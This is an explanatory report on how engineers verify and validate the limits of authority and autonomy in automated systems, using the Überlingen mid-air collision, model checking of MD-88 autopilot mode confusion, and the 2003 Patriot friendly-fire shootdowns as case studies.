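# Verifying and Validating the Limits of Authority and Autonomy in Safety-Critical Automated Systems

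## What authority and autonomy limits are, and what it means to check them

An aircraft's autopilot, a car that keeps its own lane and a missile battery that can fire without a human command all work within limits that people set beforehand. These limits define what the machine may do, how forcefully, under which conditions, and when a person has to agree or take over. Safety engineers verify that the machine stays inside the limits, and validate that the limits are right for the roads, weather and people it will encounter. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation.

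### Authority, autonomy and responsibility

Authority is what an agent, human or machine, may decide or do, and how strongly it can act. Autonomy is how far a system can pursue its task without human input. Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome, whoever carried out the action.

An ordinary car has examples of authority, autonomy and responsibility. Power steering supplies much of the force that turns the front wheels, so it has a good deal of authority over where the car goes, but it has no autonomy because it does nothing until the driver turns the wheel. Simple cruise control has more autonomy and less authority. It can hold a speed for two hours without help, but it controls only the throttle, and the driver can switch it off by touching the brake pedal. The driver is still responsible for the car's speed while cruise control is on, and gets the ticket if the car breaks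 the speed limit.

In aviation the definitions are narrower. *Aviation Safety*, a 2013 paper by Rungta, Brat and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines authority as the right or power to work the controls, or to issue traffic commands, that affect an aircraft's position, velocity or attitude. The paper calls a function autonomous if it can operate without a pilot or air traffic controller stepping in. Usage of "responsibility" is less settled. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, reserves "responsibility" for the duty to carry a task through and uses "accountability" for the obligation to answer for it. An autopilot can then be responsible for holding an altitude while the pilot in command stays accountable for the flight. Accountability in this white paper corresponds to responsibility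 in the sense given above.

That division describes most flying today. According to Blanks and colleagues, automation has limited authority over specific functions, the pilot can often revoke it in flight, and the pilot in command is responsible for everything. US rules also give only the pilot in command the power to break them as far as an emergency requires. The white paper leaves open whether software could ever hold that power. It leans towards making the organisation that operates the aircraft responsible for software's decisions, since that organisation buys and configures the automation and writes the procedures for it.

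There is no agreed test for when a machine counts as autonomous. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) would call an assembly-line robot automated, however independently it works, because its surroundings are controlled tightly enough for engineers to predict everything it does. Rungta and colleagues see no need to distinguish automated from autonomous systems. For anyone checking limits, this distinction matters less than whether someone has stated the limit, and some definitions of autonomy now include one. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' white paper *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals "within delegated and bounded authority". The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) had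 already described such systems as generally working within well-defined limits on what they can do without an operator's direct control.

### The forms a limit takes

An authority boundary is a stated limit on a system's actions. It may restrict their size, how long they last, or the states or places in which the system may take them, or it may require consent for them. For example, a car may be allowed to drive itself only on motorways.

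A car's designers might cap the size of an automated action, for example by preventing the system from braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. This is the easiest kind of limit to enforce, because the software only has to compare its own command with a number. The designers might instead restrict the states in which the system may act, for example by allowing automatic steering only between 60 and 130 kilometres an hour. This limit depends on a measurement, so a faulty speed sensor can shift the boundary without anyone noticing.

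A limit can also tie an action to a place or to a mode, which is a configuration of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. Car makers write such conditions into an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. Leahy and colleagues would like to extend the idea beyond cars, but they point out that roads are fairly structured. A robot in a home will meet situations that vary in quite different ways.

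A time limit might let the car keep steering for ten seconds after it stops detecting the lane markings. A consent requirement might prevent the car from changing lanes until the driver presses a button. This requirement is easy to program, but the driver's consent is hard to assess because software that registers the press cannot easily determine whether the driver looked in the mirror first.

### Obeying a limit and choosing the right one

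*Verification & Validation for PHM* (Brat, 2010), a set of slides by a NASA computer scientist, distinguishes verification ("Are we building it right?") from validation ("Have we built the right thing?"). *Assessment of the State-of-the-Art of System-Wide Safety and Assurance Technologies* (Roychoudhury, Reveley et al., 2017), a NASA survey, defines verification as confirming that a system complies with its requirements. It defines validation as confirming that the requirements, or the working system, meet the expectations of customers and other stakeholders for the intended purpose and in the intended environment.

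The motorway car can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose its designers capped braking at 3 metres per second squared because harder braking on a false alarm could cause a pile-up behind. In a million test runs the car never exceeds the cap, so verification succeeds. But the sensors can detect a stationary lorry only within 100 metres, and the car travels at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, which at the cap is 900 / 6, or 150 metres. The car would therefore hit the lorry at about 62 kilometres an hour while staying within its braking limit.

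The designers could raise the cap to 4.5, lower the top speed to about 88 kilometres an hour, or leave both unchanged and rely on the driver to brake harder. A driver who brakes hard two seconds after the car begins to slow has 46 metres left and must decelerate at about 6.3 metres per second squared, which ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. After three seconds, only 23.5 metres remain and the driver needs about 9.4, which is at or beyond what most tyres can do. A one-second difference in reaction time can therefore decide whether the cap is acceptable or lethal, and testing the braking software won't show how quickly drivers react.

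Something similar happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were on a collision course. Both carried TCAS, an airborne system that alerts pilots to conflicting traffic about 48 seconds before a predicted collision and issues a manoeuvre instruction at about 35 seconds. The controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and just afterwards their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. The two TCAS instructions were compatible, and under the rules, as Rungta and colleagues report them, TCAS instructions took priority over the controller's.

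Their criticism is that the certification treated TCAS as automation that flies the aircraft, when it actually gives orders to a pilot and so implicitly takes authority away from the controller. The controller was handling the sector alone, with the main radar under maintenance, the telephone system disconnected and a late arrival to look after. Checking only the collision-avoidance logic would have missed both the controller's loss of authority and these working conditions.

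Testing is the most common way of verifying software, though Brat warns against treating "validation" as another word for testing. Some requirements cannot practically be tested directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. Gathering the statistics would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. Engineers instead derive reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that together should achieve the accident rate, and verify those. The derivation can be wrong or incomplete, and the working group lists methods for checking it among the research still to be done.

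Evidence about people is harder to get. Studies that put real controllers and pilots in a simulator are expensive, run in real time and cover few situations. Computer simulations of people are cheaper but still only sample what could happen. Model checking automatically searches all of a system model's reachable states for one that breaks a stated property, but Bass, Bolton and colleagues note in *Toward an Integrated Model Checking, Theorem Proving and Simulation Framework* that it works only when the components are limited in scope. They therefore combine methods. They use a very rough model to find a suspicious scenario, refine the model until the scenario either becomes realistic or disappears, and then try to reproduce a realistic scenario in a detailed simulation.

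### How the subject got its name

The pairing of "authority and autonomy" as a research topic owes much to NASA and to NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic. NextGen's planners originally expected two to three times as much traffic by 2025. To handle it, they wanted satellite navigation, data links and new automation. These would move some tasks from ground controllers to the cockpit and others from people to machines, and safety had to be at least as good as before.

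NASA's study of how to verify and validate flight-critical systems grew out of this worry. *Verification and Validation of Flight-Critical Systems* (Brat, 2010) describes requirements drawn from talks with the Federal Aviation Administration and the office planning NextGen, and a NASA budget that called for a focused effort on the problem for the first time in many years. *An Overview of the V&V of Flight-Critical Systems Effort at NASA* (Brat, 2011) lists the effort's four themes: argument-based safety assurance, distributed systems, software-intensive systems, and authority and autonomy. Roychoudhury and colleagues explain the last theme as a need for tools to assure that new ways of operating are safe and coordinated when the amount of authority and autonomy changes.

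The longer phrase comes from *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, an October 2012 conference paper in which Morris and Young called for more weight on "verification and validation of authority and autonomy boundary conditions" and for robust protections when people take on different roles.

NASA also paid others to work on the problem. In *Integrated Model Checking and Simulation of NextGen Authority and Autonomy*, Bass, Feigh and colleagues expected people and machines to swap authority flexibly during operations, and set out to build tools that could check the bounds of human behaviour in such a system. In 2013, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, the agency gave the air-traffic technology company Saab Sensis a contract to develop methods for detecting problems in the authority that designers assign to automated systems. The company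 was to write operational scenarios and gather structured judgements from experts, for use on existing and future concepts.

A year later, *Assessing V and V Processes for Automation* (Whitlow, Wilkinson and Hamblin, 2014) set out to examine methods for judging whether a way of operating assigns authority and autonomy safely. It focused particularly on whether crews and controllers would still know what the aircraft was doing in abnormal or complicated situations. The *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* describes a later roadmap project, which Brat managed for NASA, whose aims again include finding methods to address people's changing roles and responsibilities.

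### When the roles change

A role change occurs when who controls, monitors or decides changes during operation. It is the hard case because a design that is safe with either the machine or a person in charge can still fail during the switch between them. The person who takes over may lack the information, time or practice that the designers counted on.

As automation gains authority, pilots first lose information about what it is doing. Whitlow and colleagues describe how pilots become passive supervisors, rely on the automation too much and lose track of its mode. A limit can itself trigger a mode change. In one scenario from the slides by Bass and colleagues, an Airbus A320 near 3,000 feet is descending at 200 knots on an angle the pilot has chosen, while the target altitude on the control panel still reads 3,200 feet. The pilot extends the flaps, which lowers the maximum safe speed to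 180 knots. The automation reacts to the excess speed by dropping the chosen angle and switching to a mode that prioritizes airspeed. Because the target altitude is above the aircraft, that mode is a climb. The speed protection has worked, but the pilot, who still expects to descend, no longer controls the flight path. The scenario came from a very abstract model, not an actual event, so it still needs to be checked in a simulator.

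The crew at Überlingen had only about half a minute to decide which of two contradictory orders to obey. Pilots can also lose the practice they need to take over, but this happens gradually. Morris and Young describe a cycle in which designers add automation to help pilots cope with a complicated cockpit, when simplifying the cockpit would be the more fundamental cure. Pilots rely on the automation and their manual skills fade, so the next difficulty looks like a reason to add more automation. Yet the same pilots must reclaim authority when the automation fails.

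Researchers disagree about how bad people are at monitoring automation while waiting to take over. Morris and Young say that humans are not good at monitoring in general. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues reply in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper from May 2025, that the much-cited Fitts report described people as poor passive monitors, which is a narrower claim. Designers should stop relying on human monitors if the weakness lies in human attention itself, but if it comes from dull tasks and poor displays, they can reduce it, and will need to wherever one agent acts while another is responsible for the result.

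Removing people altogether also has risks. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Because the study included only successes, the figures don't show how often pilots fail, but they suggest that crews regularly handle situations for which no designer wrote a procedure.

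Aircraft safety assessments already require analysts to state how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Neogi and colleagues report that practitioners know crews do not always react as designers anticipate, and that the industry has no well-established common document on how to validate those expectations. Long experience with conventional cockpits makes up for much of this missing guidance, but there is no comparable experience with new divisions of work between people and machines.

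Four questions apply to any particular system: what the limit is, what enforces it, what evidence supports it, and what the designers assumed about people. TCAS at Überlingen illustrates them. TCAS could tell a pilot how to manoeuvre but could not fly the aircraft. Other systems may enforce a limit through a check in the software, a person's veto, or runtime assurance, in which a monitor overrides unsafe commands during operation. TCAS had no control over the aircraft to begin with, and only a written rule gave its orders priority over the controller's. It was certified, but in a way suited to a machine that flies the aircraft itself. Its designers assumed that a crew with seconds to decide would believe TCAS over the controller.

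## The MD-88 autopilot: finding mode confusion by model checking

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Researchers observed five cases in which a crew strayed from its assigned altitude. In one, the autopilot was supposed to stop climbing at 5,000 feet, but the aircraft reached 5,500. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described the event in 1995. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses it to show how a computer can search an autopilot's design for faults of this kind.

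### A climb that didn't stop

The limit here was an altitude. A pilot sets a target and arms the altitude capture, and the autopilot climbs no further than the target. A separate setting, the pitch mode, determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a chosen rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps its speed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. The autopilot also has a level-off mode, which smooths the end of the climb. It enters this mode by itself near the target and disarms the capture when it does.

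The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode, and altitude capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered level-off mode. On the mode display, "ALT" disappeared from one window and "ALT CAP" appeared in another.

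A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, but the capture was now disarmed, so the autopilot had no altitude at which to stop climbing. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high as a voice warning sounded.

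The captain's diagnosis was wrong. The capture had armed, but turning the wheel had cancelled it. A slide titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* explains the unlucky timing. The pilot wanted a gentler level-off and checked the instruments, including the mode display, before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed during that reach, and nobody can read a display and stop a movement in a tenth of a second.

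This is an example of mode confusion, in which a system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. It also happens in real flights. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) printed a report from a DC-9 captain whose first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb. In light turbulence, neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded after the aircraft had climbed 250 feet.

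### How a model checker searches

To use a model checker, an analyst describes a system as states and transitions. A state is the set of values the system's variables have at one moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. In their review of such methods, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu give the example of a light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. The switches have four possible combinations, and flipping either switch is a transition.

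The analyst then writes a property that should always hold, for instance that the light is off when both switches are down. The checker starts from the initial state and tries every transition, then every transition from each state it has reached, until it finds no new states. If the property fails in any state, the checker prints the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample, which the designer can follow to reproduce the fault.

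Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than partially testing the real system. He still wants simulator trials with real pilots, and presents the search as a way to catch some problems earlier with little effort.

### The pilot as a second machine

Rushby's main idea was to include the pilot in the model. People who operate a machine have a simplified picture of how it works, which psychologists call a mental model. If an analyst writes this picture as a second state machine, the checker can feed the same events to it and to the autopilot's state machine and search for a point where they differ.

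Rushby assumes a pilot who reasonably believes that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and the capture controls whether the climb has an end. The pilot also reasonably believes that the capture, once armed, stays in force until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot cancels it. The pilot may know that level-off mode exists, but regards it as part of how the capture works.

The autopilot's machine has two variables: the pitch mode, with four possible values, and whether the capture is armed. The pilot's machine has one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target. The pilot can select airspeed, vertical speed or altitude hold, or press the capture button, which toggles the capture between armed and disarmed. The other two events are the aircraft nearing the target and reaching it. Nearing the target puts an armed autopilot into level-off mode but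 doesn't change the pilot's expectation.

The autopilot will stop at the target if the capture is armed or if it is already levelling off. The property is therefore:

pilot expects a stop = (capture armed OR pitch mode is level-off)

Rushby checked both machines with Murphi, a model checker developed at Stanford University. Murphi took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time to find a sequence of three events that breaks the property.

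| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot stop at the target? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the target | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

These are the steps that mattered in the simulator. The captain's earlier switch to airspeed mode is missing because it did no harm. The model has no clock, so the checker would find the same fault if the captain had turned the wheel ten seconds after the mode change. For the same reason, a designer can't use the result to estimate how often pilots will run into the fault.

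The model also has no altitudes or speeds, and it allows some impossible sequences, such as arriving at the target before coming near it. If no sequence in this loose model breaks the property, then none in a more tightly constrained system can. The looseness causes an occasional false alarm, which the analyst removes by adding detail. The argument requires the mode logic to be right, and Rushby admits to having no idea whether the model, which was a demonstration of the method, accurately represents the real autopilot. In *Murphi busts an altitude* (1999), Palmer later used the same checker to analyse an automation surprise.

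### Repairs that caused new faults

Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already analysed the event in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. According to Rushby, they searched a formal description of the autopilot by hand for features that tend to mislead operators. One such feature is a mode change that the operator did not command, such as the switch to level-off mode. They proposed leaving the capture armed until the autopilot is holding the target altitude. Rushby made this change in the model, then kept revising and rechecking it until the model checker found no more problems.

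| Change to the autopilot | What the checker found |
|---|---|
| Keep the capture armed until altitude hold begins | The original sequence is now safe. But if the pilot presses altitude hold partway up, the capture disarms while the pilot expects it to remain in force. |
| Make altitude hold suspend the capture instead of disarming it | That sequence is now safe. But if the pilot presses the capture button again during level-off, the capture disarms and the aircraft levels off anyway. |
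| Ignore the capture button during level-off | No disagreement in any reachable state. |

Leveson and Palmer did not report the altitude hold problem in their manual analysis, although Rushby also found it in their specification. They had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, and that the autopilot might alternate rapidly between pitch modes unless designers added damping.

The last run is small enough to check by hand. The repaired system has seven reachable states and six events, which makes 42 combinations of state and event. The third change blocks one of them, pressing the capture button during level-off. This leaves 41, which is the number the checker tried.

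The third change is somewhat suspect because it alters the modelled pilot as well as the autopilot. In Rushby's code, the block applies to the whole event, so the modelled pilot also stops expecting the button to cancel the capture. A real pilot who didn't know about the block could still be surprised after pressing the button. Rushby says the best solution is not obvious, and he chose this one for simplicity.

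Some newer autopilots arm the capture differently. According to Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)*, a page from a pilot's manual, activating vertical speed or airspeed mode automatically arms the capture if the pilot has set a target, so a pilot who selects vertical speed also gets the altitude limit. The autopilot still makes some mode changes by itself that need checking, such as switching from capture to altitude hold within 50 feet of the target, according to Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026).

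Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment, and the checker found many disagreements. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the two machines then agreed after every pilot action, which is when Rushby considers agreement to matter. The light would have been less useful on the original design, where the capture was disarmed both when the aircraft was levelling off and when it was climbing without limit. A pilot would also have had to check the pitch mode to tell the two apart.

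### Whether the display shows enough

Rushby's pilot makes a mistake because of a reasonable but incomplete belief, which better training might correct. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) ask whether a pilot who has learned the manual and reads every display could predict what the autopilot will do next. They studied the autopilot of an unnamed modern airliner and worked out its behaviour from extensive simulator flights. Pilots already used the phrase "kill the capture" for its tendency to miss the selected altitude.

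The altitude at which this autopilot begins to level off depends on the rate of climb. It begins when the height remaining to the target altitude is v² / 2a, where v is the rate of climb and a is the vertical acceleration it uses to level off. This is also the formula for a car's stopping distance. If a is a twentieth of gravity, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute begins to level off about 345 feet below its target, and one climbing at 4,000 feet a minute begins about 1,380 feet below.

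The autopilot compares any new target with the altitude at which it began to level off. Suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet began to level off at 26,400 and is now passing 26,700. If the pilot selects 26,500, the autopilot will capture the new altitude, but if the pilot selects 26,300, it will ignore the new altitude and climb without any limit. Both targets are below the aircraft, and no cockpit display shows the 26,400 that separates them. The training manual also wrongly stated that selecting any altitude the aircraft had already passed would cancel the capture.

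Degani and colleagues found several reports of trouble with this behaviour in NASA's database of pilot-submitted incident reports. One crew was at 26,500 feet, levelling off for 27,000, when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude, which cancelled the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude. By then they were at 28,500 feet, a 2,000-foot climb that would have taken nearly seven minutes at that rate.

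To find such problems systematically, the researchers paired each state of the autopilot with the state a pilot would infer from the manual and the display. The interface fails if an action that looks the same to the pilot can lead to different results in ways that matter for the task. Here, the task was to know at every moment whether the aircraft would capture the selected altitude. The check found two ambiguous actions: changing the target during level-off, and turning the vertical speed wheel in one version of altitude hold. Better training alone would fix the first only if pilots memorised the altitude at which every level-off began.

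Displaying everything would remove the ambiguity but might overwhelm the pilot with detail. Degani and colleagues therefore look for the minimum information the pilot needs. They group states the pilot does not need to tell apart, and split a group only when the same action would have significantly different results depending on the state. In one small example, a machine has three safe states and one dangerous one, and the user must know which buttons are safe to press. Two of the safe states have the same safe buttons, so the display can show those two states as one.

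### Modelling what people do

These analyses mostly concern what a pilot knows or expects, but Bolton and colleagues also review work that models what people do. In this work, the analyst writes out a task step by step, combines it with a model of the machine and its surroundings, and checks whether the combined model can reach an unsafe state. For the MD-88, the task might be to set the altitude, confirm that the capture is armed, select a way of climbing and watch for the level-off. The analyst could then model a pilot who skips the confirmation or touches the wheel too late, and check which of these errors takes the aircraft through its assigned altitude.

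Other checks examine only the interface. In a study that Bolton and colleagues describe, Campos and Harrison modelled a hospital syringe pump with 54 interface states and tested whether a user could get from each state to every other. This kind of check can find a dead end in the menus but not a nurse's misunderstanding of what the pump is doing, so the models of knowledge and tasks are worth the extra work.

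### How far to trust the result

A model checker's answer is only as good as the models it searches, and the model of the person is the hardest to get right. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, point out that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, whereas a person's behaviour depends on psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. Workload, trust and boredom all affect performance, and none is easy to define or measure directly. Rushby's approach does not account for a pilot who is overloaded or who recalls the wrong mental model under pressure.

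Pilots also differ in what they know. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% of the answers were complete and correct. A state machine that represents a well-informed pilot would therefore misrepresent most of the respondents on the hardest event.

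Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, reply that the purpose is to find bad designs, which doesn't require an accurate model of any particular pilot's thinking. Psychologists can use observation and questionnaires to discover a pilot's mental model, but comparing it with the autopilot mainly gives information about that pilot. Rushby and colleagues prefer a generic model drawn from training material, or from a simple requirement such as a button working as a toggle. If an autopilot contradicts its manual, something needs fixing, whatever individual pilots believe. The manual that Degani and colleagues examined is an example.

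This reply works well for the faults a checker finds. A counterexample is a specific sequence that designers can try in a simulator with real pilots, and if it is harmless, they have wasted little effort. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the design fits one model of the pilot, and a different model might still expose a fault. Rushby therefore describes the work as refutation, a search for bugs, and does not claim to prove their absence.

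The other difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with every independent on-off variable, so 20 variables give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion. Rushby considered tens of millions of states routine, and more compact ways of representing them extend the range, but Bolton and colleagues still list this growth among the method's main limits. Continuous quantities such as speed are harder to handle. At the time of the review, techniques that work with them directly could cope with about half a dozen. Theorem proving, in which an expert guides a computer through a mathematical proof, avoids this limit in principle, but it takes far more skilled labour and is less likely to reveal a problem that nobody anticipated.

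Analysts usually respond by leaving detail out of the model, as Rushby did in replacing altitude with "near" and "arrived". This can hide faults. Rushby's model has no event for changing the target altitude, so it could never have found the fault that Degani and colleagues describe. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs the search with simulation, as Bass, Bolton and colleagues do. Analysts can also write a contract that states only what the human and machine parts may assume about each other, so that they don't need a full model of the person.

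Researchers have since applied similar checks to systems for drivers. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for two kinds of ambiguity in a specification. With the first kind, two systems built from the same specification could behave differently. They found 23 transitions where this could happen and traced them to three major ambiguities. With the second kind, the system does not effectively tell the driver what state it is in. They wrote properties to detect this, and 52 transitions violated at least one of them. These figures count places in a specification where a driver could become confused. Measuring how many drivers actually would be confused requires experiments with people.

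## Patriot missile defence in 2003: automatic engagement and the operator's veto

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control cabin where a small crew watches a computer display. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Unlike the MD-88's captain, who misunderstood what the autopilot was doing, the crew that shot down the Tornado understood their display well enough, but it gave them wrong information.

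### What the computer and the crew each decided

Patriot has two engagement modes. In both, the computer tracks and classifies objects and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator orders it. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator vetoes the launch.

Even when a person gives the final order, the computer has done most of the work leading up to it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that its operating protocol was largely automatic. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for such a design.

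Commanders had also limited what Patriot could shoot at. Its job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that fall on their targets from high altitude. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. These limits depended on how the computer classified each target, so an aircraft mislabelled as a missile became a permitted target. A faulty speed sensor can shift the limits of a car's automatic steering in a similar way.

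### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, reports that the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun to descend. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their display, indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An electronic identification query brought no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

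The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the software had applied its criteria as programmed. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Checking that the crew and the software followed their instructions would not have revealed the fault, which was in the instructions themselves.

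The unanswered query came from the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery's equipment for sending the encrypted version, Mode 4, was working. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A procedure existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure.

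All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The inquiry counted the missing code as a contributory factor. But loading it might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It called the battery's isolation "autonomous" operation, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in autonomous mode. Here "autonomous" meant that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that the missile launched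 itself.

### The F/A-18

Much less is public about the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had classified the aircraft as an attacking tactical ballistic missile. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not describe what the crew saw, what they did or how long they had. In March 2004, seven months into their work, the Board's members were still receiving a further assessment of the incident. They cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

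The loss of the F/A-18 shows that Patriot could mistake a piloted aircraft for either of the two kinds of missile it was allowed to engage. That counts against the Ministry of Defence's statement, quoted by FlightGlobal, that the Tornado's loss resulted from "unique circumstances". The F/A-18 case is poor evidence about human review, however, because the public summary does not show whether the crew of the battery that fired had a realistic chance to stop the launch.

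### Why the right to refuse didn't protect the Tornado

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to fire the missile themselves, so replacing a veto with a consent requirement would not have saved the aircraft. Whether operators must approve a launch or can only veto it, they need a reason to doubt the computer and enough time to act on that doubt.

The crew had little reason to doubt the alarm. The software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew had to rely on the same missing reply for confirmation. A single fault aboard the Tornado therefore helped cause the alarm and then appeared to confirm it, which made the crew's check much less useful than one based on separate evidence.

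The crew had a minute, longer than drivers usually get when an automated car hands back control. Waiting might have prevented the shootdown, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also a risk to the crew themselves, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

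Training had given operators little practice in spotting false alarms, which mattered more in Iraq than it would have in a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in 5,000 produced a false missile track, there would be about eight false alarms alongside nine real missiles, and nearly half of all alarms would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same eight false alarms would be less than 1% of the total, and a crew that trusted every alarm would nearly always be right. The one-in-5,000 rate is invented, but at any small, fixed rate of false tracks, the software's alarms deserve less trust when real attacks are rarer.

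Patriot's record against real missiles also gave crews good reason to trust it. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

*Patriot Wars* (2017) is by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence. Hawley concludes that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice if its crew lacks adequate training, whatever the crew's formal powers. The RAF inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. Both can be right, because the crew had completed a course that taught them to recognise generic threats and did not focus on false alarms.

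### The case for blaming identification and coordination

Others can reasonably argue that the main faults were in the identification equipment and in coordination between forces. The RAF inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. Of the eight contributory factors it listed, only three concern how Patriot and its crew decided to fire: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, and the firing doctrine and training. The other five concern the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's IFF, the routes planned for returning aircraft and the instructions given to aircrew. The planners wrote the return procedures without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

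The Defense Science Board's findings also support this view. The first shortfall it listed was the very poor performance of Mode 4. The second was the lack of a shared picture among Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships. The Board considered both problems wider than Patriot. It also described a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Patriot's launch rules could not have prevented that attack.

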